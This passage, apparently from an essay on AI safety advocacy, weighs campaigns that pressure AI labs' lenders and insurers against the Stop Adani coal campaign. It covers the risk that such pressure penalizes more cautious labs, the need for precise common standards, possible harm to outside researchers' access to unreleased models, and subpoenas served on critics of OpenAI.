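Which competitor benefits matters much more in a campaign for AI safety than it did for Stop Adani, because a less careful lab might replace the one that lost its partners. Stop Adani mainly had to consider competitors when estimating how much coal others would burn. If one AI lab can't pay for its chips, another will probably buy them. Pressure on lenders would also have the most effect on labs that rely on outside money, and the least on a company like Google that can pay for data centres from its profits.

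Campaigners could penalize the more cautious labs. A lab that publishes its safety tests gives critics more to quote, and one with a reputation for responsibility has more to lose from a protest. The Midas Project tried to avoid this by targeting companies that lagged behind on safety. Lenders or insurers could also require the same safeguards from every lab, such as tests by outside experts, so that none gains by refusing.

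A common standard would need precise wording. In 2023 Johnston worried that AI safety had nothing like the detailed rules for cage-free eggs. Companies readily promise to take safety seriously. Stop Adani's demand was easier to explain, because a company either insured the mine or didn't. A lender asked to support "responsible" AI could sign the promise and change nothing, much as some insurers adopted coal policies full of exemptions.

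Campaigns could also harm researchers outside the labs, who often need the companies' permission to study unreleased models. A lab could withdraw that access from organisations it associates with a boycott. Harris suggested that some groups work with companies while others confront them. This worked in animal welfare, but it would protect researchers less well if the same donors paid for both kinds of group. The Midas Project acknowledged that some philanthropic institutions found campaigns against labs hard to fund for "reputational and strategic" reasons.

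There is no public evidence that a lab has punished researchers for pressure on its partners, but there has been too little such pressure to expect any. However, Field reports in *Nonprofits That Lobbied to Regulate OpenAI Face Legal Subpoenas* that critics of OpenAI, including the Midas Project and Johnston, received subpoenas, apparently in connection with the company's court battle with Elon Musk. A subpoena orders its recipient to hand over documents or testify, whereas Adani sued Ben Pennings for damages. Even so, answering a subpoena can take a lot of a small organisation's money and time away from campaigning.
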